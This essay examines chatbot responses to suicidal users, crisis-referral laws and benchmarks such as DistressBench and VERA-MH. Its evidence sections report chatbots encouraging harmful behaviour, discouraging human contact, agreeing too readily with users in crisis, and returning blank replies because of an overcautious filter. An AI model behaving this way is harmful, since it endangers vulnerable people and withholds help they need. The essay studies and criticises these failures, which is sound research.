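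For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK with conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. The interviewees found chatbots useful for everyday worries but did not want to rely on them in a crisis. One said that if she were actively suicidal, she would need to phone her GP (family doctor). Another recalled that a chatbot had told her to call her GP when she felt really low, and she had found this very helpful. Interviewees wanted clear routes to human help and opposed a ban on using chatbots for mental health.

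Most of these interviewees were imagining a crisis. The Americans in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* described one they had been through, and none of them had called a helpline. The groups also differed in that all of the British interviewees had been in therapy, and Purohit and Heuer excluded people with diagnoses such as bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. A GP may also be easier to call than a stranger on a helpline. Still, a company shouldn't assume that people in a crisis will do what they expected to do when calm. It could ask users while they are well whom they would want to involve, as OpenAI does with its trusted contacts.

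### Preference and safety

People at risk may prefer a response that leaves them in more danger. Varadarajan and colleagues discuss an influential theory of suicide in which the belief that others would be better off without you contributes to the desire to die. The person who wrote at five in the morning that everyone would have an easier week without them may hold this belief. A chatbot that lets them avoid bothering anyone respects their wishes, but they miss a chance to find out that a friend would have been glad to help. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Zhao and Epley in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them, though these experiments didn't involve people in crisis.

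Users' satisfaction is also a poor guide to safety. In the same survey, people with recent suicidal ideation reported about as much benefit from AI as other respondents, but more harm. Two-thirds of those with active suicidal thoughts said that a chatbot had at some point encouraged or normalized harmful behavior, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Among people without active suicidal thoughts, 44% said so. The chatbots may have made some people worse, or people who were already worse may have had riskier conversations. Surveys also can't include anyone who died after receiving a comforting but inadequate reply.

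The best reply to this objection is that a referral can't protect someone who doesn't use it, so people's preferences affect their safety even when those preferences are unwise.

An invented example shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose 100 people at risk write to a chatbot that immediately offers to transfer them to a counselor. Thirty accept, and 70 close the app. With a second chatbot, which asks what makes it hard to talk to someone and offers several options, 20 people contact someone, 70 keep chatting and 10 leave. Count each human contact as 1 unit of benefit, leaving as 0, and continued chatting as *v*. The second chatbot does more good if

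20 + 70*v* > 30,

or if *v* is greater than 1/7. Chatting would need to be only about 14% as helpful as reaching a human. But if it makes people worse on average, *v* is negative and the immediate transfer is better, even though most people refuse it.

None of these studies followed people over time to see who stayed safe, so none measured *v*. Varadarajan and colleagues state that their participants' preferences don't predict safety or effectiveness in a real crisis. A company therefore can't use these surveys to decide when to override what someone wants. The argument about unused referrals is also weaker for an emergency dispatch, which doesn't depend on the person's cooperation.

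For ordinary referrals, these studies support asking people what is stopping them. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) recorded whether chatbots asked about barriers to seeking outside help. It also counted how many refusals, up to ten, a chatbot would continue recommending that help through. Both measures are necessary, because a chatbot that repeated "please call 988" after every refusal would get a perfect score for persistence without learning why the person refused, such as a fear of the police.

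## Laws that require a crisis protocol

Some legislatures have already decided, in part, when a company should override what a user wants, a question that user surveys can't settle. California and New York require companies to refer users of companion chatbots to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts. Illinois restricts who may offer therapy, and China requires companies to call a guardian or emergency contact.

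### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text of New York's law under the title *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

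| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those that reply in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship | Those designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal conversation |
| Main exemptions | Customer service, productivity tools, game characters that can't discuss mental health, simple smart speakers | Customer service, internal business tools, products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help |
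| Trigger for a referral | The user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | The system detects suicidal ideation or self-harm in what the user expresses |
| Required referral | A crisis service, such as a hotline or text line | The same |
| Rest of the protocol | Prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address the danger |
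| Publication | Details of the protocol online, and a yearly report from July 2027 | None |
| Who can go to court | Anyone injured by a violation | The state attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day, paid into a suicide prevention fund |

Both laws almost certainly cover apps such as Character.AI. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) finds it less clear whether they cover general chatbots. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so ChatGPT could qualify because some people use it for company. New York's covers only systems designed to have all three features. A company might therefore avoid New York's law by making sure its chatbot never asks about a user's feelings unprompted, though this would do little to make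 the chatbot safer.

The different triggers matter when a classifier misses a message. If it missed the five-in-the-morning message, a New York court would presumably ask whether the company had made reasonable efforts to catch messages like it. California's law applies based on what the user expresses, whether or not the software notices, so a company there might have more trouble excusing a miss. Neither law settles whether "everyone would have an easier week without me around" expresses suicidal ideation.

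Both laws require that the user get a referral, but companies can still choose its wording, how often to repeat it, whether it appears in a banner or in the model's own reply, and whether the conversation continues. Claude's banner, which lets the conversation continue, would satisfy either law's referral requirement, as would a chatbot that showed 988 and then refused to write anything more.

SB 243's other duty, to have a protocol that prevents "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content," could restrict the conversation much more. The law doesn't define that phrase. It could cover only encouragement and dangerous information, or it could cover any discussion of suicide, including the direct question that 988 counselors have to ask everyone. The broader reading has some support, because the yearly reports must describe protocols that "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal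 ideation or actions with the user."

Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died, also seems to read the law broadly. In CP24's *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* (2025), she welcomes it because, she says, chatbots will no longer be able to talk to a child or vulnerable person about suicide.

The narrow reading makes more sense, because a chatbot can hardly refer someone to a suicide hotline without mentioning suicide. But a cautious legal department might still prefer a model that never raises the subject. Such a model wouldn't ask the person who wrote at five in the morning what they meant.

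### Adam's Law

Hours after signing SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. The bill would have banned companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots couldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations (Newsday, 2025). Newsom feared that this could amount to a total ban. His concern was reasonable, because no developer can guarantee that a generative chatbot will never produce a particular kind of content.

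In September 2026 he signed a more detailed law for children, SB 1119, also called Adam's Law. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From July 1, 2027, any company that lets children use its companion chatbot will need a crisis protocol that includes a clear referral. If the company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must also do at least one of two things:

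- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, and tell the child it is doing so;
- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly to 988 or a similar helpline.

This fits the earlier formula for when to escalate, because alerting a parent can do more harm than showing a phone number. The company doesn't have to notify a parent if the alert could expose the child to serious harm, for example by revealing to a hostile family that the child is trans. Children with linked accounts must also be told beforehand that the company may contact a parent. The warning is fair to them, though some will write less honestly because of it.

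Other provisions require a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. A similar rule for adults might have led someone to test Tessa's generative feature before the public used it. If the company has alerted a parent, or knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records would give investigators evidence beyond each side's account in a lawsuit.

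The default one-hour limit on a child's session is more awkward because it makes no exception for a child who is in crisis when the hour ends. Claude's usage limit caused Hepburn a similar problem.

### Other states and Congress

Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, as Eichen and Leong report in *Chatbot laws* (2026). Oregon and Washington based their laws on SB 243, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, and both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

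Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists "crisis referral interruptions" among Oregon's requirements. If this means the referral must interrupt the conversation, Oregon regulates timing more closely than California does. Oregon also requires annual filings and lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation.

Washington requires a crisis protocol to identify eating disorders as well as suicidal ideation, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Users of the eating disorder chatbot Tessa might have benefited from such a requirement. But a suicide hotline is usually the wrong referral for someone who asks how to eat less, so protocols in Washington will need more than one fixed reply.

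Idaho and Nebraska passed safety laws for conversational AI that take effect in July 2027. Tennessee prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals.

Congress could replace this patchwork with a single standard. Singer and Sheehan mention a bipartisan bill from Senator Josh Hawley to protect children from "predatory AI chatbots," and IAPP's *A view from DC* notes federal proposals to restrict chatbots. Until such proposals become law, they don't require any company to show a helpline. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how several leading chatbots affect children.

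### Illinois restricts therapy instead

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It contains no crisis protocol. Professionals can use AI for tasks such as scheduling and record-keeping, but they can't let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or "detect emotions or mental states." Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

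The ban on detection could remove a useful safeguard. A therapist might want software to scan the messages that patients send between sessions and flag any that suggest suicidal thoughts. The act may prohibit this even if the therapist reads every flagged message, because suicidal ideation is presumably a mental state and the act makes no exception for emergencies.

The act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioral health, but exempts self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy. A company that offered Therabot to the public as treatment would probably break the law, no matter how many staff monitored the conversations. A companion app that never mentions treatment might be legal, even if its users have much the same conversations with fewer safeguards. The act doesn't require the app to do anything if a user mentions suicide.

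Adam's Law restricts AI treatment more narrowly than the Illinois act. A companion chatbot may try to diagnose or treat a child's mental health only if it is intended for that purpose, is regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration as a medical device, and is subject to federal health privacy law. This gives developers a legal way to offer treatment, which the Illinois act does not.

### China's draft and final measures

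China's regulators initially wanted to require a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm. This requirement was in the Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025).

The final measures, which took effect on July 15, 2026, don't include this requirement. The table compares the draft with a translation of the final text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

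| | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of replies | Preset templates that comfort the user and encourage them to seek help | Content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help, with no mention of templates |
| When suicide is clearly a danger | A human takes over, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes, for example by offering assistance, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
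| Who has to name a contact | Minors and older people | Users in general |
| Fines under the measures themselves | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, with the highest fines reserved for violations that harm someone's life or health |

*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from the consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes the new duty to intervene as softer. It suggests that regulators removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. Regulators now require less of companies in a crisis but can fine them more for failing to comply.

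There were reasons besides cost to drop the takeover. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that another person suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse.

Daum's concern also applies to calling someone's emergency contact. China's measures don't require the advance warning and human review that OpenAI built into its trusted contact feature. They limit the duty to cases of clear danger, which should prevent many false alarms. But companies have to decide what counts as clear danger, and a company with the weaker hypothetical classifier described earlier would be wrong about 88% of the people it flagged. Some users will presumably name a contact who knows nothing about them, or avoid mentioning suicide.

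Another article requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it from prolonging the interaction to keep them there. This is a sensible rule against addictive design, but a chatbot that asked a user in crisis "Before you go, are you safe tonight?" might violate it.

### Reasons for a legal minimum

Companies have commercial reasons not to interrupt a conversation. In a leaked strategy paper, OpenAI counted interactions with real people as competition, and Character.AI announced its crisis pop-up after a family sued. If the law requires a crisis referral, a company can't drop it to keep users engaged. The law also binds companies that wouldn't adopt a rule voluntarily, such as the maker of Nomi.

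A referral is also easier to check than good judgment. A regulator can type an explicit statement of suicidal intent and see whether a helpline appears. Users can read a published protocol to find out roughly what to expect.

The penalties may be too small to worry a large company, though. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts China's highest fine at about $30,000, an amount New York's daily penalty could reach in two days. Chinese regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service, a much more serious threat. In California, a person who sues has to show that the violation injured them, which is difficult if they might have ignored the referral the company failed to give.

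According to Singer and Sheehan, California relies heavily on the threat of lawsuits and gives companies latitude in how they reduce the risk, while China prescribes more of the steps and enforces them through regulators. Neither approach had been tried at scale when they wrote in February 2026.

### Defensive referrals

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that TechNet, an industry group, thought SB 243 would stifle innovation, while Common Sense Media and another child safety group objected to the bill's "industry-friendly exemptions."

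The law penalizes only one of the two ways to get escalation wrong, a problem that neither criticism addresses. Under SB 243, a company can be sued for omitting a required referral but not for showing a needless one. In the earlier formula, the threshold for escalating depends partly on *C*, the cost of a needless escalation. If a company considers only its legal risk, *C* is zero and so is the threshold. Its safest policy would be to show a helpline to anyone who sounds sad, even though some users resent these referrals and many ignore them.

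In practice *C* isn't zero, because annoyed users leave. The commercial motive that makes a legal minimum necessary also discourages companies from showing needless banners. A greater risk is that a company will protect itself by also ending the conversation, as SB 243 allows. A legislature could reduce that risk by stating explicitly that a chatbot may ask about suicide and keep talking after the referral.

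Companies might also treat the legal minimum as all they have to do. A chatbot could show the 988 number when required and still write something cruel in the next sentence. SB 243 partly guards against this because its duties add to those under other laws, so a family could still sue over the cruel sentence.

### What California's first reports will reveal

From July 1, 2027, companies must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports will cover 2026. They must also describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The office will post data from the reports online, which should make companies' rules easier to compare.

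The number of referrals will be much harder to interpret. In the earlier hypothetical, a classifier scans a million users, of whom 1,500 show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose each flagged user gets one referral.

| Classifier | People with signs who get a referral | Needless referrals | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Misses half of those it used to catch | 675 | 9,985 | 10,660 |
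| Raises a tenth as many false alarms | 1,350 | about 1,000 | about 2,350 |

If the classifier missed half of the people it now catches, the total would fall by only 6%. If it raised 90% fewer false alarms, the total would fall by 79%, and a reader might mistake the improvement for carelessness by the company.

The total doesn't show how many people received a referral either, since ten referrals to one person count the same as one referral to each of ten people. SB 243 also doesn't specify whether to count only Californians, or whether a helpline that the model mentions in its own reply counts as a referral. Two companies with identical systems could therefore report very different numbers.

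The office could still use a count to detect a very poor system. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% held for a chatbot with ten million weekly users, about 15,000 of them would show explicit signs in a week. A report of 2,000 referrals for the whole year would deserve an investigation. But the reports won't include the number of users, so the office would have to get that figure elsewhere.

An earlier version of the bill, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have collected more information. It required companies to report how often suicidal ideation came up and whether the user or the chatbot raised it, and to undergo regular outside audits. The office could then have compared how often a system detected danger with how many referrals it made. The count of times a chatbot raised the subject would have been harder to use, because it would have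 included both harmful suggestions and careful questions about whether someone was safe.

The enacted law still requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation," but the report may contain only the referral count and the protocols, not the measurements. A company that knew how many users had gone on to call a helpline could publish that number only outside the report.

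Adam's Law brings back independent audits, though only of child safety. The audit reports will be confidential, but the attorney general will publish an annual report on them starting in 2028.

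## Tests with simulated conversations

California's reports will show how many crisis referrals a company makes, but not the quality of the rest of each reply. Researchers can study that quality with simulated conversations, in which clinicians or a language model play the user. This method puts nobody in danger and lets researchers test every chatbot in the same situations. OpenAI and Anthropic run similar tests on their own models, but each company decides what counts as a good reply.

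### A rubric for each conversation

*DistressBench*, which the data company Scale AI released in October 2026, contains 718 conversations in English. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages, which cover 23 kinds of problem, including suicide planning, psychosis and grief. The user writes once in 299 of the conversations and three times in nearly all the others.

Each conversation has its own *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring the reply. A language model drafted most of the rubrics from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. They also gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20, depending on how much it mattered in that conversation. Three other models judge whether the chatbot's final reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides. The score is

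*S* = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *mᵢ* is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A model's overall score is its average across all 718 conversations, with three attempts at each.

The table shows three replies to the five-in-the-morning message, assessed against an invented rubric. One gives only the 988 number, another offers to draft the email and asks about suicide, and the mixed reply does all three.

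| Criterion | Weight | Number only | Email and question | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes that the writer may be suicidal | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asks directly about suicide | 18 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Names 988 | 12 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suggests a way to feel calmer | 8 | No | No | No |
| Helps with the email | 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contains nothing dangerous | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
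| **Score** | **60** | **28/60 = 47%** | **40/60 = 67%** | **52/60 = 87%** |

If the clinician had swapped the weights of the question and the number, the first two replies would have tied at 57%. The weights can therefore determine whether a rule-following or a tailored reply scores higher in a single conversation. They matter much less over hundreds of conversations. When Scale AI's researchers weighted every criterion equally, no model moved more than two places in the ranking.

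The best of the 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Answers written by the clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the rubrics when they wrote them. Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%.

Meta's models took the top three places, and Meta has a large financial interest in Scale AI. In June 2025 it agreed to buy 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. *DistressBench* doesn't mention this. One of the three judges was also a Meta model, so the paper reports checks for favoritism. Removing that judge lowered the scores of Meta's models about as much as those of models from unrelated companies, and a panel of three different judges produced the same top five. Biased judging therefore probably doesn't explain Meta's lead. The checks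 can't show whether Meta had trained its models on similar material from Scale AI, which sells training data.

### Recognizing a crisis and acting on it

The *recognition-action gap* attracted more attention than any other result. Scale AI's researchers found that in 12,824 of the 36,337 cases (35.3%) where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about resources, such as naming a particular crisis service. In the invented example, the reply with the email and the question shows this gap because it recognizes the danger but doesn't name 988.

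Most of the gap consists of conversations in which the chatbot offered help that was incomplete or too general. The researchers read 200 conversations from the gap and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, while 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route at all. If the sample is typical, that is about 2% of the conversations in which the model recognized the crisis, rather than a third.

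In the October 2026 TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) wrote that new research had found chatbots good at spotting distress but likely to "frequently fail to refer users to resources." The research was probably *DistressBench*, since the timing and main finding match. If so, Nix's summary overstates the problem.

The scoring rule also widens the gap, because judges give credit only for the final reply. In 21% of the multi-turn conversations in the sample, the chatbot had earlier suggested a way to get help and did not repeat it. At least one respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* would probably have preferred that the chatbot not repeat it.

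The next table shows how the 25 models did on each of the seven dimensions. The last column gives the share of criteria on which two clinicians agreed when judging the same reply.

| Dimension | Median model | Best model | Clinicians agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% | 85.9% |
| Avoids harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% | 84.4% |
| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% | 79.7% |
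| Recognizes the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% | 75.1% |
| Gives suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| De-escalates | 46.0% | 74.6% | 80.9% |
| Explains that it isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% | 92.8% |

Several models passed more than 85% of the criteria on compassion but fewer than half of those on de-escalation, which here means giving the person practical steps to reduce their distress. The best model's 74.6% shows that current models can do considerably better.

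The very low score on the disclaimer criterion, in the last row, is less worrying. The model that drafted the rubrics had instructions to include this criterion every time, so the criterion was closer to a fixed rule than to a clinician's judgment about one person. Clinicians kept it in most rubrics but gave it little weight. Dropping it raises models' overall scores by at most 3.9 points.

Models may leave things out because they disagree with the clinicians about what makes a good reply. Scale AI's researchers showed each of 22 models one of its own failed replies beside a clinician's reply that met the missing criterion. In a separate question, they told the model the criterion and asked which reply met it. For failures that made up 85% of the lost scoring weight, the model could tell which reply met the criterion but didn't consistently prefer it. When the missing item was a resource,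 models explicitly defended leaving it out 39.4% of the time.

Style probably explains part of this, because models chose the alternative more often when another model had written it (34.0%) than when clinicians had (10.4%). The experiment also can't show who was right, but it suggests that a company relying on a model's judgment will sometimes get a different standard from the one its clinicians would set. A company that wants a helpline in every reply to a stated suicide plan should probably put that requirement in writing.

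A fixed rule can also fail badly. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a filter blocked the text. This happened in 34.2% of attempts at conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. The filter seems to have reacted more to agitation than to suicide risk. Scale AI's researchers couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, and users of Claude's own app may never encounter it. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have given these empty replies the highest score.

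### Long replies and divided clinicians

Muse Spark 1.2 also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 across all models. Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, and within the same conversation they tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.43). After adjustment for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came first.

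The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes more words than a phone number. But 747 words take about three minutes to read, and none of the seven dimensions measures whether an exhausted person would finish reading them. ChatGPT's bulleted advice to Sophie Rottenberg, which her mother thought was easy to ignore, might have scored well on a checklist.

The recognition-action gap is hardly affected by length. It was 36.5% among the shortest quarter of replies and 33.7% among the longest.

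Clinicians disagreed most about whether a reply had recognized the distress. *DistressBench* attributes this to its own instructions, which didn't specify whether a reply had to name the danger or could just act on it. In the invented rubric, the reply with only the number passes the recognition criterion because it mentions suicide. A stricter clinician might fail it on that criterion because an automatic sentence isn't a response to this particular writer, and the score would drop from 47% to 27%.

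Three clinicians rated how safe each whole reply was and whether they would send it. Their agreement was barely better than chance, at about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for sending, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on individual criteria was much higher, at 0.64. Breaking a reply into small, checkable parts evidently makes scoring more consistent, but it may leave out much of what makes a reply good. A reply that a clinician would send met more of the criteria than one they wouldn't about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

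### One rubric for every conversation

In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a test that applies the same rubric to every conversation. Most of them work at Spring Health, a mental health company. They wrote profiles of 100 imaginary users, of whom 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. A language model plays each user, typically in two conversations of up to 30 turns.

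A second model then judges the chatbot by working through a flowchart of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. The questions cover whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of AI. The model rates the chatbot on each of these as best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful, or marks it as not relevant. A single serious failure is enough for the worst rating.

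A shared rubric is a good way to check whether a chatbot follows a rule, such as asking directly about suicide when there are signs of risk. It applies the same requirement to every chatbot in every conversation, and a company can see exactly which step its model missed. But a shared rubric can't specify what a particular person needs. The VERA-MH rubric has no criterion for helping someone with an email to their boss, whereas a clinician writing for *DistressBench* could add one.

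VERA-MH is better than *DistressBench* at testing whether a chatbot adapts to an answer. If the chatbot asks the five-in-the-morning writer what they meant, the simulated user can say "I just need a day off" or admit to suicidal thoughts. In the second case, the chatbot can give the crisis line in its next reply. In *DistressBench*, the user's later messages are the same whatever the chatbot asks. An ideal test would combine a rubric for each person with a simulated user who can respond to the chatbot's questions.

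Both tests show that models are weak at guiding users to human care. *DistressBench* reports that when other researchers used VERA-MH on ten general-purpose models, none scored above 30 out of 100 on this standard. It includes encouraging professional care and addressing what stops someone from seeking help, so giving a phone number is not enough. Belli and colleagues also score only the text that a model writes, so a company gets no credit for showing a crisis banner beside the conversation.

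In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians used an earlier version of the rubric to rate 90 simulated conversations. Their agreement with each other was 0.77 on the same kind of scale, and the automated judge's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.81. This is good evidence that the rubric is usable, but all six clinicians worked at Spring Health and had trained together, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

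In 27.5% of the remaining disagreements, one clinician rated the chatbot's behavior as best practice while another considered it potentially very harmful. The automated ratings missed 15% to 23% of the behavior that most clinicians had put in the worst category, depending on the model used as judge.

### Companion apps and general assistants

Most tests send messages directly to a model, but people use products, which have their own instructions, characters and safeguards. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested products through their public interfaces. The researchers, mostly from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, had a language model play six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow. Each person had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. The team collected 960 conversations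 of 20 turns each and used a model to count harmful behaviors, such as validating a harmful belief or discouraging human contact.

Three Character.AI characters showed at least five instances of harmful behavior in 85% to 93% of conversations, and the one presented as a therapist was the worst of the three. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.3, 77% for Replika, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

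Grok fully recognized the danger in 85% of its conversations, so its main problem was how it responded afterwards. When the user had a plan, the share of Grok's conversations with at least five harmful behaviors rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23% to 10%. GPT-5.5 seems to have responded more safely when the danger was greater. Liao and colleagues caution that the judge may also react differently to more explicit messages.

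One model, GPT-5.4, judged every conversation. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviors, but the study doesn't report checking whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. Some error is likely, but it would have to be very large to explain the difference between 10% and 85%.

An earlier study of simulated teenagers in crisis by Brewster and colleagues also found companion apps worse than general assistants, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. The companions did worse on all five measures, which included empathy, referrals and recognizing when someone needed a professional. The general assistants still failed to refer users to suitable resources in about a quarter of conversations. Brewster warned that overall quality was hard to judge because the study had no comparison with real clinicians.

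Model rankings depend heavily on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 were statistically indistinguishable in *DistressBench*, at 68.8% and 68.0%, both below the median. In Liao and colleagues' study, Gemini reached the threshold of five harmful behaviors more than three times as often as Claude. Northeastern Global News describes another test, in which Grok did as well as Claude's Sonnet model.

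Different model versions may explain some of this, but the tests also measure different things. A cautious chatbot can avoid harmful behavior for 20 turns and still omit half of what a clinician wanted, so a company that quotes only its best result may be accurately reporting a fairly narrow skill.

### Whether models tailor their support

To fit a reply to someone, a chatbot first has to recognize their emotional state. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 simulated conversations run by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most helped too readily with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. A chatbot that wrote the email to the boss but ignored the sentence before it would be making a milder version of the same mistake.

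Chatbots also often don't ask enough. In half of the conversations that Bentley and colleagues studied, the automated judge found that the chatbot failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. The chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are now old. A 2024 study by Chiu and colleagues found that models playing therapists tended to offer solutions when clients shared emotions, as poor human therapists do. Advice given that early can't be very individualized, because the chatbot hasn't learned much about the user.

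*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (Star, Aquilina and Lin, 2026) examined how support changes as someone gradually explains a problem. The researchers took 472 posts from five Reddit communities, divided nearly all of them into short pieces and sent these one at a time to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Another model labeled each reply with up to three kinds of support, such as advice, empathy or teaching.

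The researchers also used a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to estimate each model's internal representation of the user's distress. They trained the probe on the numbers inside the model while it processed a conversation. This representation may differ from how the user feels.

As estimated distress rose from none to moderate or higher, the share of Llama's replies that taught the user something, such as a fact or a skill, fell from 35.8% to 8.3%. The share that validated the user's view as reasonable rose from 28.4% to 59.4%. OLMo also taught less, but its rate of validation hardly changed. The fall in teaching is the more reliable result because human annotators agreed poorly on what counted as validation.

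These models change their support with the person's apparent state, but not always helpfully. In one conversation, a 16-year-old whose girlfriend was pregnant said he had no idea what to buy or where to find parenting courses. Llama gave him some suggestions and told him he was "going to be an amazing dad!" When the researchers sent the whole post at once, the reply included advice to talk to a trusted adult, take parenting courses and plan his finances.

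Less teaching could sometimes be the right choice, because someone in acute distress may not want an explanation. Star and colleagues didn't measure whether users would have found the replies helpful. Their models are much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. The probe also rarely estimated that a user had no distress, so the largest contrast depends on relatively few replies. Still, a company could run the same analysis on its own model to check whether it stops giving practical help when people sound upset.

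### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs enough cases in which escalation is wrong. In *DistressBench*, 714 of the 718 rubrics include a criterion about resources, so a chatbot that recommended a crisis line to everyone would rarely lose points for it. VERA-MH has ten users with no risk and two conversations with each. A chatbot that raised no false alarms in those 20 conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 14%. VERA-MH's rubric also rates a false alarm as suboptimal at worst, never as potentially very harmful.

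Matched pairs of conversations would test for both kinds of error. Suppose the five-in-the-morning message follows either "I've covered three night shifts in a row" or "I've been saying goodbye to people." A chatbot passes the pair only if it offers an immediate handoff to a counselor in the second case and not in the first. A chatbot that always or never offers the handoff passes no pairs, and one that offers it at random with probability *q* passes each pair with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%. The handoff suits this test better than a helpline link, because a needless link does so little harm that it might be sensible to include it in both replies.

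Simulated conversations also have to be long. The chatbots in a test reported by Education Week (2025) did worse in longer exchanges than on short prompts, as Claude did in Anthropic's tests. *DistressBench* includes a separate set of 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one Gemini model behave badly. They succeeded in 18, most often by getting it to agree too readily with a user in crisis. The result is a warning about one model under pressure, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

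Long tests usually need a language model to play the user, and these simulated users aren't fully convincing. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians rated how realistically they communicated at an average of 2.9 out of 5, and complained that the users repeated themselves. The simulated users were also told how openly to discuss suicide, but clinicians' ratings of their openness matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. This is a serious weakness, because chatbots are most likely to miss danger when people only hint at it.

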